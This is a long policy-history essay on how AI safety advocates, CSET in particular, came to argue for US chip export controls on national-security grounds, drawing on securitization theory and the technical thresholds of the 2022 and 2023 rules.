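# How AI safety advocates came to argue for chip controls on national-security grounds

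## Why AI safety advocates care about chips, and how an issue becomes a security matter

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose main stated aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Many of them want governments to limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, so advocates often ask for chip controls, which are government limits on who may buy, receive or remotely use advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them.

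In October 2022 the United States imposed its first broad chip controls, which were aimed at China and justified on national-security grounds. That justification differs from the fear that advanced AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, but between about 2017 and 2026 many advocates who held that fear argued in Washington for chip controls as a way to keep China behind. Judging what they gained or lost by doing so requires separating a rule from the reasons people give for it.

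### What chips offer

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and the first two are information. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip is a physical object, and while one user runs a job on it, nobody else can use that capacity.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues at length from this difference. Its nineteen authors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere, and include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They start with the importance of compute. The amount that developers used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and more compute had reliably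 produced more capable systems.

They then argue that governments can control computing power. Large training runs are hard to hide because they take tens of thousands of linked chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields. By the paper's calculation, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, whereas nobody has a good measure of how much talent a laboratory employs. Supply is also concentrated, with a single manufacturer producing the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and a handful of companies dominating chip design and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

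When Sastry and colleagues propose ways to use this control over chips, they mostly do not name a country. They discuss an international register of AI chips, compulsory reporting of large training runs, physical limits on how many chips an owner can network together, and arrangements that would require several parties to consent to a risky training run. They also acknowledge that satellites may locate a data centre without showing what runs inside it, that better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, and that some narrow systems with dangerous abilities need little of it.

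The paper is unenthusiastic about export controls. It cites them as proof that governments already govern compute, but says it does not mean to call them wise or effective. The drawbacks it lists include sharper geopolitical tension, a stronger incentive for China to build its own chip industry, the loss of beneficial uses in the countries affected, and more power for those who keep their chips. It calls for research into narrower alternatives. The best-known properties of chips therefore support some kind of control, but do not determine who should be controlled.

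### Two arguments for the same rule

The safety rationale goes roughly as follows.

1. A sufficiently capable AI system could do catastrophic harm, through misuse or by escaping human control, whoever built it.
2. Nobody can build such a system without a very large amount of compute.
3. Governments can find and restrict large amounts of compute more easily than data, algorithms or people.
4. Governments should therefore control who gathers that much compute, and on what conditions, at home as well as abroad.

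The national-security rationale shares the middle of this argument and has different ends.

1. Advanced AI will bring military and economic power to the states that lead in it.
2. China is a rival and would use that power against the United States and its allies.
3. China depends on chips and chipmaking machines that the United States and its allies can withhold.
4. The United States should therefore withhold them, and keep its own developers ahead.

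The safety rationale depends on AI being dangerous even to the people who make it, while the national-security rationale depends on AI being useful to them. A person can consistently believe both, since a technology can be powerful and hard to control, but neither belief implies the other.

In the short run, the two rationales recommend much the same policy. If China cannot buy the chips, fewer developers reach the frontier and the leaders have more time before anyone catches up. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim of current US policy as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States time to advance its own, though it expresses doubt that hardware controls can stop China. According to Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, American controls in the high Cold War were likewise meant to secure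 "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union. Safety advocates and national-security advocates can back the same export rule for years without agreeing on what the lead time is for. Safety advocates want the leader to use it to test its systems and slow down if they look dangerous, while national-security advocates want the leader to use it to widen the gap.

The safety and national-security rationales first diverge over how to treat American developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Under the safety rationale, such duties naturally accompany an export rule. Under the national-security rationale, they burden the home side in a race, unless the danger is to the nation itself. The White House did treat an American product as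 a national danger in 2026, when it briefly applied export controls to two models from the US company Anthropic, reportedly because one of them improved hacking capabilities. CEPA, a think tank, judged that the risk was overstated and that the episode was bad for the reputation of American suppliers. Tech Policy Press found that the legal novelty was applying rules written for single transfers of an item to a model that customers access continuously over the internet.

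Allied states raise a similar difficulty. An uninspected training run in London should worry a safety advocate about as much as one in Shenzhen, while a national-security advocate can welcome compute in Britain as long as it does not leak to rivals. The two disagree most about a deal with Beijing. A safety advocate who thinks an American system could cause the catastrophe should value an agreement that binds both countries more than a control that binds only one. A national-security advocate would see such an agreement as giving up the advantage the controls were meant to secure, unless China gave up more.

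It is therefore fair to ask whether export controls count as AI safety at all, and people who work on the subject disagree. Zilan Qian argued in an essay that they do not, and that Americans who treat the two as the same offend Chinese colleagues and spoil the chances of working with them on other safety problems. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by a writer who works on export controls, accepts much of the complaint but rejects the conclusion. The writer argues that existential risk (here, the risk that AI destroys humanity) grows as powerful AI spreads, and that controls slow the spread. In the writer's view, American researchers go wrong only when they infer that everyone should therefore support the controls, because they forget to ask "who gets to hold the keys". People in Beijing may agree that few should hold them and still object if all the holders are American.

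The writer replies with an analogy to nuclear weapons, ranking three policies in the same order for both nuclear weapons and AI. In the nuclear case, the best policy is to stop other countries from getting the bomb while cooperating with them on reactor safety. Stopping them without cooperating comes second, and cooperating without any restriction comes last. This ranking is plausible for a weapon whose owner decides whether to use it, but less so for a technology that might do damage by accident. Those who already have the technology could cause an accident too, so a policy that leaves them alone addresses only part of the danger.

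Near the end of the reply, the writer concedes that there is no clear safety reason to stop Chinese companies from developing frontier models, since current ones seem well short of dangerous. The writer suggests that Washington ban chip sales but let Chinese firms rent compute in the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous workloads. The safety rationale alone would support much the same policy, because the hardware stays where someone can switch it off. But several earlier proposals, which Sastry and colleagues cite, had treated this kind of remote access as a loophole in the 2022 controls and tried to close it.

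### How an issue becomes a security matter

Scholars of the Copenhagen School call it securitization when a speaker moves an issue from one kind of reason to the other. Ole Wæver set out the theory in the 1990s, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it most fully in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

Securitization begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, which the theorists call the referent object. For most of modern history the referent object has been the state, but a speaker can also name a culture, an economy or the human race. The speaker's claim is only a "securitizing move" until an audience, such as a parliament, a ministry or the public, accepts it. If the audience does, it allows measures that the usual rules would have prevented, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a decision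 without the normal debate. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people weigh an issue against other goods and bargain over it.

Wæver borrowed from the philosophy of language the idea that some utterances are actions, as when saying "I promise" makes a promise. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he argued that when a representative of the state calls something a matter of security, the state similarly thereby claims a "special right" to use whatever means will block it. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Saying that someone securitized Chinese AI describes how an argument affected its listeners, and China may still be as threatening as the speaker said.

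The theorists do not recommend framing issues as security matters. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics", and his formative example was Cold War Eastern Europe, where regimes could label almost any contact with the West a threat and then suppress it. Western negotiators made progress by persuading those regimes to treat fewer things as threats. Wæver warned reformers in particular that those in power ultimately decide what counts as security and can change their definition at any time, which puts an activist who presents a problem as a security matter at a disadvantage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy* includes a harsher criticism from a commentator who argues that national security serves to maintain and expand state power, often making people less safe.

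Wæver applied the warning to environmentalists, who in the 1980s had begun to speak of "environmental security" because the phrase attracted money and attention. He thought the drawbacks outweighed these benefits. The language of security developed around conflicts in which one state tries to impose its will on another, and pollution involves no such intent. The word "security" also leads people to expect the state to provide the defence.

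Both points apply to AI, though Wæver wrote long before anyone argued about chips. A laboratory accident has no enemy behind it, and even an AI system with its own aims would not be a foreign power, as China is. For an advocate who wants officials to treat AI as a security problem, an argument about China therefore fits the way officials already think far better than an argument about losing control of AI, whichever danger is greater.

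*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) found that China's central government also presents AI as a security matter, to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. The paper argued that the resulting techno-nationalism could hurt China's own AI industry.

### One rule in two sentences

Suppose a rule barred companies from shipping advanced AI chips to China without a government licence. A safety advocate might defend it by arguing, "An AI system that escapes human control could kill people in every country, so nobody should send the chips needed to build one to a laboratory that no inspector can enter." A national-security advocate might say, "China's army will use these chips to overtake ours, so Washington must stop the sales now." The parts of the theory apply to these arguments as follows.

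| Element | Safety sentence | Security sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A researcher or safety organisation | An official, a legislator, or the same researcher |
| Threatened object | Humanity | The United States and its allies |
| Source of the threat | An uncontrolled AI system, whoever built it | The Chinese state and its army |
| Audience | Governments generally, Beijing included | US officials and members of Congress |
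| Acceptance | Several governments agree on common limits | Washington issues or tightens a licensing rule |
| Exceptional measure | Inspection of every large developer | Denial of a commercial product to one country |

The safety argument would justify much more than the export licensing rule. It applies equally to an uninspected laboratory in California, so policymakers who really accepted it would also have to regulate American companies. The security argument supports the export rule but nothing further, so an official persuaded by it has no more reason to deal with AI safety once the shipments stop.

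### Objections to the theory

The table also exposes weak points in the theory. A licence requirement is hardly an emergency power. Governments have licensed exports for decades through permanent offices with published procedures, so on a strict reading the chip controls might not count as exceptional. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) objects that the Copenhagen School looks for a dramatic moment of speech and misses how officials can slowly turn an issue into a security matter through routine work. It cites Didier Bigo's work on immigration, which became a security issue in Europe partly because police and border agencies took charge of it. Chip controls fit this account fairly well. Once an export-control office handles AI chips, its daily use of forms and performance thresholds makes them a security matter, even if no minister gives a speech about them.

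Another weakness of the theory is that it makes everything depend on the audience's acceptance but gives no clear test of it. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the literature, reports that scholars have proposed a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but points out that policies change by degrees. It also distinguishes moral support from formal support. In 2003 Tony Blair lacked the British public's backing for the invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which was the support he needed. The audience whose consent is needed for an export rule may be even smaller, because the Commerce Department can write one without a vote in Congress. An advocate may need to convince only a few dozen people, most of whom already think in terms of rival states.

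McDonald also objects that the theory, by focusing on leaders, leaves out people who cannot make themselves heard, a point he takes from Lene Hansen's work on the silencing of women. His other objection is that the theory treats security as bad by definition. He cites Amnesty International's campaign over Turkey's treatment of the Kurds, *No Security Without Human Rights*, in which activists used the government's own language of security to criticize it. An AI safety advocate could similarly argue that officials should count loss of control as a threat to the nation. This second objection has force because it shows that a security argument need not end in secrecy or hostility, and that the Copenhagen warning describes a tendency one has to check case by case.

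### What 25 American texts show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied the theory to AI in the United States in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. Both work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research, so they belong to the community that worries about such risks. They chose 25 "speech acts" that were formal statements made through established channels by sources with the authority to shape debate. They searched government departments' websites for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risk or emerging threats, and added statements by scientists and technical experts, and press coverage from CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often codes appeared together.

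Researchers found two ways of talking about AI within government. In threat language, officials name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action. In risk language, they describe harms that might arise from many causes and call for precaution through regulation. Biden's 2023 executive order uses risk language. Of the codes the researchers assigned to its text, 20.3 per cent were "regulation" and 1.6 per cent were "militarization". The figures were 3.3 and 10.7 per cent for the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, and that report referred to China 696 times. Most of the scientific statements named humanity as the threatened party, which scholars call macrosecuritization. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was an exception because it presented the "free world" as under threat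 and China as the rival.

The authors attribute threat language to perceived geopolitical rivalry and the mandates of defence bodies. They attribute risk language to administrative agencies, which use existing regulatory tools to turn new worries into routine oversight. They attribute the scientists' language to the cross-border nature of the danger and to experts who use their standing to reach governments. They also consider whether the party in power matters, since threat texts came mostly from the first Trump administration and risk texts from Biden's, but call the evidence inconclusive.

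They are less pessimistic than Wæver about the consequences of securitization. National securitization can push states to militarise AI, race each other and refuse agreements. At the extreme, a state that feared defeat might strike a rival's data centres. But measures taken to protect one country can also protect everyone else. If Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it would also keep those models from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme for its own reasons, and the world became safer. The authors conclude that the outcome depends more on how a speaker describes the threat and what measures follow than on whom the speaker claims to protect. They favour the language of risk and an eventual return to ordinary politics.

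The study's evidence supports its description better than its forecasts. It covers only twenty-five texts, ranging from a one-sentence statement on extinction risk to long official reports, so a few long documents dominate the totals. A national security commission talks about adversaries almost by definition. The article reports no check on whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way, and none of its nine most frequent codes concerns chips or compute. Above all, the method records what speakers said but cannot show whether an audience accepted it, which is the step that turns a securitizing move into securitization. The claims about arms races and spillovers come from earlier scholarship and reasoning, and the counts do not test them.

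### Belief, tactic and coalition

A study of texts also cannot show why a speaker chose the words. Securitization theory helps little with this, because it describes how speakers present an issue as a security matter and how audiences respond, and leaves motives aside. Critics of AI safety advocates often assign them a motive, usually that they wanted to disguise one concern as another, but this is one of several possibilities.

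An advocate who tells a Senate office that advanced chips must not reach China may sincerely believe it. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* is an example of sincere belief in both rationales. It predicts that the controls will reduce existential risk and expresses hope that they will also hinder surveillance and human rights abuses by authoritarian governments. An advocate who believes both rationales misleads nobody by emphasizing different reasons to different listeners.

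In tactical framing, by contrast, the advocate supports chip controls because they believe AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, but talks about China because the listener will act on that. The claims about China may well be true, but the listener still gets a false idea of what the advocate wants, and may be surprised when the advocate later asks for limits on American laboratories.

Groups in a coalition can support the same rule without changing their arguments, since each can give its own reason in public. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* lists China hawks and protectionists among the supporters of export controls, alongside researchers who care only about safety. An advocate in such a coalition who never used the China argument may still owe the policy to people who did.

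One public sentence is usually compatible with all of these. Better evidence comes from what the same person tells different audiences, from any private documents that have become public, and from what the person supports when the two rationales favor different policies. A proposal to let Chinese companies rent American compute under inspection would be a fair test, because someone who cares only about safety could accept it, while someone who wants to keep China behind could not.

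## 2017–2021: The first arguments for limiting China's access to chips

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do), and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was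 a sales pitch.

In 2018, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which required the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies. In November, the department listed AI among the candidates and invited comments. Congress also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that year. So when AI safety advocates brought Washington their first proposals on chips, it was already treating AI as a security matter but had not decided which items to control.

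### An early warning about race rhetoric

In an early 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to talk of an AI race. They distinguished the danger of race rhetoric from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that the rhetoric could do harm by itself, because people who expect the winner to take everything have less patience for safety work and for agreements with the other side, and because rivals who hear such talk may start to race. The paper asked AI researchers to respond to the rhetoric and to look for ways of describing AI that would encourage countries to cooperate.

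This was an argument about incentives, and in 2018 there was little evidence to test it against. But it came more than four years before the first broad chip controls, so it did not rely on hindsight. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since put it more strongly. In an article based on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, Transformer quotes him calling the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", which could bring about the race it describes.

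### A think tank founded on worries about accidents

Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had a similar worry and paid for the most influential early work on chips. In January 2019 it awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) described the center's purpose as nonpartisan analysis and advice for policymakers. Two more grants in 2021 brought the foundation's total to about $102 million.

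Open Philanthropy explained its reasons on its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to intervene more in AI as research advanced, and wanted them to have good advice. It thought security policymakers often cared too much about technological superiority, a view it took from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. Superiority does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than from any one part. The foundation's examples were arms races and first strikes by states afraid of losing their weapons. It warned that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse".

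To raise this concern with government, Open Philanthropy chose people whom officials already trusted. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Their colleagues included William Hannas, formerly the lead China science analyst at the CIA's open-source branch, and Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on arms control at the Pentagon.

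The foundation listed several reservations about the grant. CSET's advice might be premature, since people understood little about the risks of advanced AI. CSET might also do harm by drawing attention to AI as a security matter and provoking regulation too early. This concern resembles Ole Wæver's warning that activists who call something a security problem lose control of what follows, although Wæver was worried about state power. The grant page does not mention chips or export controls.

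### From chipmaking machines to finished chips

CSET was still little known on 10 January 2019, when Matheny set out its position in a letter responding to the Commerce Department's request for comments, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. He opposed most of the controls the department might consider. Matheny argued that controls on AI software would fail because software is easy to copy and hard to define in law, and that they would drive foreign researchers out of American laboratories. Controls on AI chips, he argued, would push other countries to make their own. He recommended controlling the machines that make the chips, along with a few products that authoritarian states could misuse, such as tools for censorship and mass surveillance.

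The reasoning depends on how companies make chips. Engineers design a chip with specialised software, and a factory called a fab builds it in layers on silicon. Lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern, while other machines deposit material, etch it away and check the result. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing technology with a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors and cheaper, faster computing. In 2020 the most advanced chips were labelled 5 nm.

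Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, worked out the argument in detail. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) identified lithography as China's main choke-point. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), a brief published with the Brookings Institution, used this finding to propose a policy. Khan wrote the brief with Carrick Flynn, who had come from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) added a long list of options.

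1. Serious AI work needs chips at or near the leading edge. Khan estimated in 2021 that a developer confined to chips just short of the 16 nm generation would pay about five times as much for the same computing as one with 5 nm chips.
2. Very few factories can make such chips. Only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea had reached 5 nm, and a new factory at that level cost more than $10 billion.
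3. Those factories depend on machines from a handful of countries. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and Chinese companies about 2 per cent. The Dutch company ASML alone made extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, at more than $100 million each. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next most advanced kind, known as argon fluoride immersion.
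4. China was subsidising its factories far more than its toolmakers. Of the first $12.7 billion that one state fund spent, 65 per cent went to factories and 8 per cent to equipment and materials. Chinese factories were therefore growing with imported machines.
5. If the three countries refused to sell the machines, China would have to keep importing advanced chips from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Those governments could then refuse particular buyers, such as the Chinese army, and keep selling to everyone else.

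The case for controlling chipmaking equipment before chips rested heavily on one episode, the building of the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When US export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, the Chinese builders used locally designed ones, and the supercomputer was the world's fastest for two years. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) suggested that a Chinese factory might have made the replacements with imported American equipment. If so, the United States had blocked the chips while letting China buy the equipment to make substitutes. But Flynn admitted that the manufacturer was uncertain.

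CSET wanted a small legal change. Export lists already covered many of the machines, but a CSET paper of October 2020 noted that officials had historically approved most licence applications. Khan and Flynn asked the three governments to presume refusal of licences for lithography machines capable of 45 nm or below. They calculated that if China lost all its capacity at 45 nm and below, its share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent after adjusting for the quality of the chips. In 2021 Khan was more cautious, rating a 45 nm threshold only moderately effective in the near term because Chinese factories already owned many of the relevant machines. He thought that limits at 28 or 16 nm would work better for longer.

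Khan's account of the drawbacks also changed. In 2019 he warned that controls could increase tension with China and provoke retaliation, and that equipment companies might lose revenue or move abroad, as satellite makers had done under earlier US controls. The main text of the Brookings brief mentions a near-term loss of revenue but not retaliation, so anyone who read only the brief would have thought the policy less risky than Khan had first described it. The 2021 paper discusses China's possible responses again.

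### What each paper would control, and why

Flynn's brief repeated most of the points in Matheny's letter and explained them at greater length. He compared general-purpose AI software to a machine shop because it can be used to make many specialised tools. American companies were already giving this software away, so he argued that blocking its export would be futile and would anger researchers whose goodwill the government needed. He considered specialised software for weapons or policing a better target, but said existing rules mostly covered it.

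| Author | Date | Would control | Would leave alone | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | January 2019 | Chipmaking equipment; some surveillance and censorship products | Most AI software; AI chips and their designs | Democratic lead, security, human rights |
| Khan | December 2019 | Advanced lithography machines, as an option with listed costs | No proposal on finished chips or AI software | American and allied technological lead |
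| Flynn | February 2020 | Chipmaking equipment; specialised military and surveillance software | General AI software, most datasets and, for the time being, AI chips | Democratic lead, security, human rights |
| Khan and Flynn | April 2020 | Equipment for 45 nm and below; chips for China's military and surveillance agencies | Chips for peaceful commercial use | Chinese weapons and surveillance; leverage over Beijing |
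| Khan | January 2021 | Equipment, materials and some software; chips for dangerous uses; large cloud purchases | Chips for civilian use | All of the above, plus secure supply, arms races and unsafe AI development |

The first four documents barely mention the concern that led Open Philanthropy to fund CSET. They do not discuss accidents or loss of human control over AI, and they discuss misuse mainly as something authoritarian states do to their own citizens or with their armies. Their most consistent theme is that democracies lead in AI and should keep that lead.

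Khan's 2021 paper was the first to give an explicit safety reason, in a box headed "An AI Governance Proposal". He suggested that the United States and its allies record who bought the chips used to train the most advanced systems, and how many. They could then restrict any buyer found to be developing AI in ways that might start "a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems". But the records would cover only sales to or within "countries of concern", so the scheme would not have applied to an American company that cut corners on safety. This limit came partly from export law, which governs what leaves the country and who receives it, and restraining dangerous developers everywhere would have required a different law.

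The papers do not fully match the national-security rationale either. None of the five documents, including Matheny's letter, proposed a general ban on selling AI chips to China. Khan argued in 2021 that a broad ban could do irreparable damage to American chipmakers, because private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on foreign chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in Chinese subsidies. Under his proposal, a commercial Chinese laboratory could have kept buying the best chips available. For people who feared a catastrophic accident in such a laboratory, the proposal offered some knowledge of its purchases and the ability to stop them later, but no immediate delay.

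These documents leave out accidents, and it is hard to tell whether that is because the risk mattered less to the writers or because officials were not asking about it. The Commerce Department had asked about national security, and officials might not have read a reply on other grounds. Some of the safety community's vocabulary does appear. CSET's *AI Chips*, which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann in 2020, said that later work would examine how the chip advantage could ensure the "beneficial development" of AI. That phrase was common among people who worried about existential risk, but a reader in the Pentagon could have interpreted it in many other ways.

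Researchers outside CSET also adapted to this audience. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the subject as a question of American technological leadership and the rise of China. It appeared in *War on the Rocks*, which describes itself as a site for national-security insiders. All three researchers were connected with Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. In March 2021 they joined Khan and others in publishing *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a survey of the US government's powers over AI. The paper's acknowledgements list Flynn, Matheny and Toner, as well as Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy. Safety researchers, their funder and the people proposing chip controls were therefore reading one another's drafts, though this is not evidence that they agreed on what to argue.

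### Was CSET hawkish?

People close to CSET have disagreed about its attitude to China. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good and that gave Open Philanthropy many of its ideas. In an online discussion some years later, one participant recalled that CSET under Matheny strongly opposed escalation. According to this participant, its staff thought false alarm would feed an arms race, so they showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed. Another participant replied that the export controls were a central example of hawkishness, and that everything they had read in favour of them was about beating China. The first conceded that the chip work was more ambiguous, but had the impression that some of the people involved saw it as a merit that the controls set China back without directly speeding up American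 AI. Both relied on their own impressions, and the second described some related claims about the wider community as rumour.

In December 2019, CSET analysts Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated that the Chinese government spent far less on AI research than some American commentators had supposed. In his letter to the Commerce Department, Matheny wrote that the United States had historically invested more in AI than China and would probably keep its lead. CSET researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Will Hunt opposed large new restrictions on immigration because American chip companies depended on foreign workers. In China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*, Khan said that the controls themselves should achieve their security goals "while minimizing collateral effects".

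Chinese weakness was also a premise of the case for controls, so this evidence settles less than CSET's defenders suppose. Khan and Flynn reported that almost all Chinese chipmaking capacity was more than a decade behind the leading edge. They concluded that the United States should act while China still needed foreign machines, though a reader could also have concluded that there was little to be alarmed about. The published record clears CSET of inflating the Chinese threat to sell the policy. It also shows that CSET's chip researchers wanted to preserve an advantage over China, which is what many critics mean by hawkish.

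In testimony to the Senate in March 2021, Khan asked for export controls so that democracies would lead in advanced chips. He also urged the United States to look for ways to work with competitors, including China, to build confidence and "avoid races to the bottom". A critic called this paradoxical. The two policies are consistent if the controls are meant to prevent particular uses and the cooperation is meant to prevent accidents, but for this to work, Beijing would have had to see them as separate.

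### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, gave the equipment argument official backing. Its early recommendations, quoted by the law firm MassPoint PLLC, included export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment". Matheny, a member of the commission, made the same case to the House Budget Committee in September 2020.

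In its final report in March 2021, the Commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and pay for several sources of leading-edge production at home. It also wanted the US, Dutch and Japanese governments to agree to refuse by default any licence to sell China the two most advanced kinds of lithography machine. Khan had proposed the same default for the same machines two months earlier.

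The Commission had a different purpose. It specified how far behind China should remain, whereas Khan and Flynn had presented China's dependence mainly as a way to police how the country used its chips. The Commission also combined the controls with measures to speed up the American side. Transformer reports that it asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the military and AI companies. The argument that controls would slow one competitor without accelerating the other did not apply to this package, which was much closer to the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had warned against in 2019.

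CSET probably had some influence on the Commission's chip policy, though how much is uncertain. Matheny had recommended equipment controls before the Commission issued any report, and he then helped to write its advice. The Commission could also have reached the policy without CSET, since anyone who studied the industry could see how much depended on ASML. The Dutch government decided in 2019 not to renew the company's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and Khan's first brief on lithography did not appear until that December.

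## October 2022: The first broad chip controls and who shaped them

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces US export rules, issued the first broad chip controls. They applied to a class of chips and to all of China, whereas earlier US restrictions had mostly named individual Chinese companies and laboratories. In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen called the new controls a landmark in US-China relations.

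The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China an advanced AI chip or a computer containing one, with a general presumption that officials would refuse. The Bureau also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. This stopped TSMC in Taiwan from supplying China with the chips that Nvidia could no longer sell it. American suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, or certain kinds of advanced memory, and US citizens and companies needed one to help run them.

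The Bureau's official rationale for the rule was national security, with human rights in support. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. It also cited an American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It did not list AI accidents or loss of human control over AI among its concerns.

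The Bureau also bypassed the usual procedure for such a control, under which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets companies and the public comment beforehand on controls for emerging technologies. It cited "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions" and took comments only after publication. In securitization theory, a speaker names a threat to justify an exception to normal procedure, as the Bureau did here in print. The exception was modest, since US agencies have long been able to skip public comment on matters of foreign affairs.

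### How officials measured a chip

The Bureau used two measurements to separate chips for training large AI systems from those in phones and laptops. The 2022 control covered a chip only if it reached the limit on both.

One was processing power. Officials multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each value the chip handles. They later named the result total processing performance (TPP). The limit was 4,800. A chip can often do twice as many operations on values half as long, so without the multiplication, a chip's score would depend on which kind of operation its manufacturer quoted.

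The other was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting its working memory. The limit was 600 gigabytes a second in both directions combined.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was then a standard chip for training large models. Its TPP can be calculated from Nvidia's published speeds as follows.

| Bit length | Trillions of operations a second | Speed × bit length |
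|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19.5 | 1,248 |
| 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8 | 624 | 4,992 |

The highest result counts, so the A100 has a TPP of 4,992, which is 4 per cent over the limit. (The Bureau excluded the speeds, twice as high, that Nvidia advertised for calculations in which the chip skips some of the zeros.) The A100's links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. Both limits are so close to the chip's specifications that officials very probably chose them with the A100 in mind.

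A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to lower only one. It kept the A100's processors, cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. The A800 still had a TPP of 4,992 but didn't need a licence.

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so slower links make the chips spend more time waiting for data. Engineers can recover some of that time by dividing the work so that less data moves between chips, and a job that fits on one chip is unaffected. Nvidia made the same change to the newer H100, whose TPP is about 15,800, and called the Chinese version the H800. For several months in 2023, Chinese developers could therefore legally buy a chip with more than three times the permitted processing power, as long as its links were slow.

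### The 2023 revision

By June 2023, the administration was considering broader limits, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023). It announced them on 17 October 2023 (Henshall, *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China*, 2023). The Bureau dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under the control. The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, now needed a licence regardless of its interconnect speed, and so did the H800.

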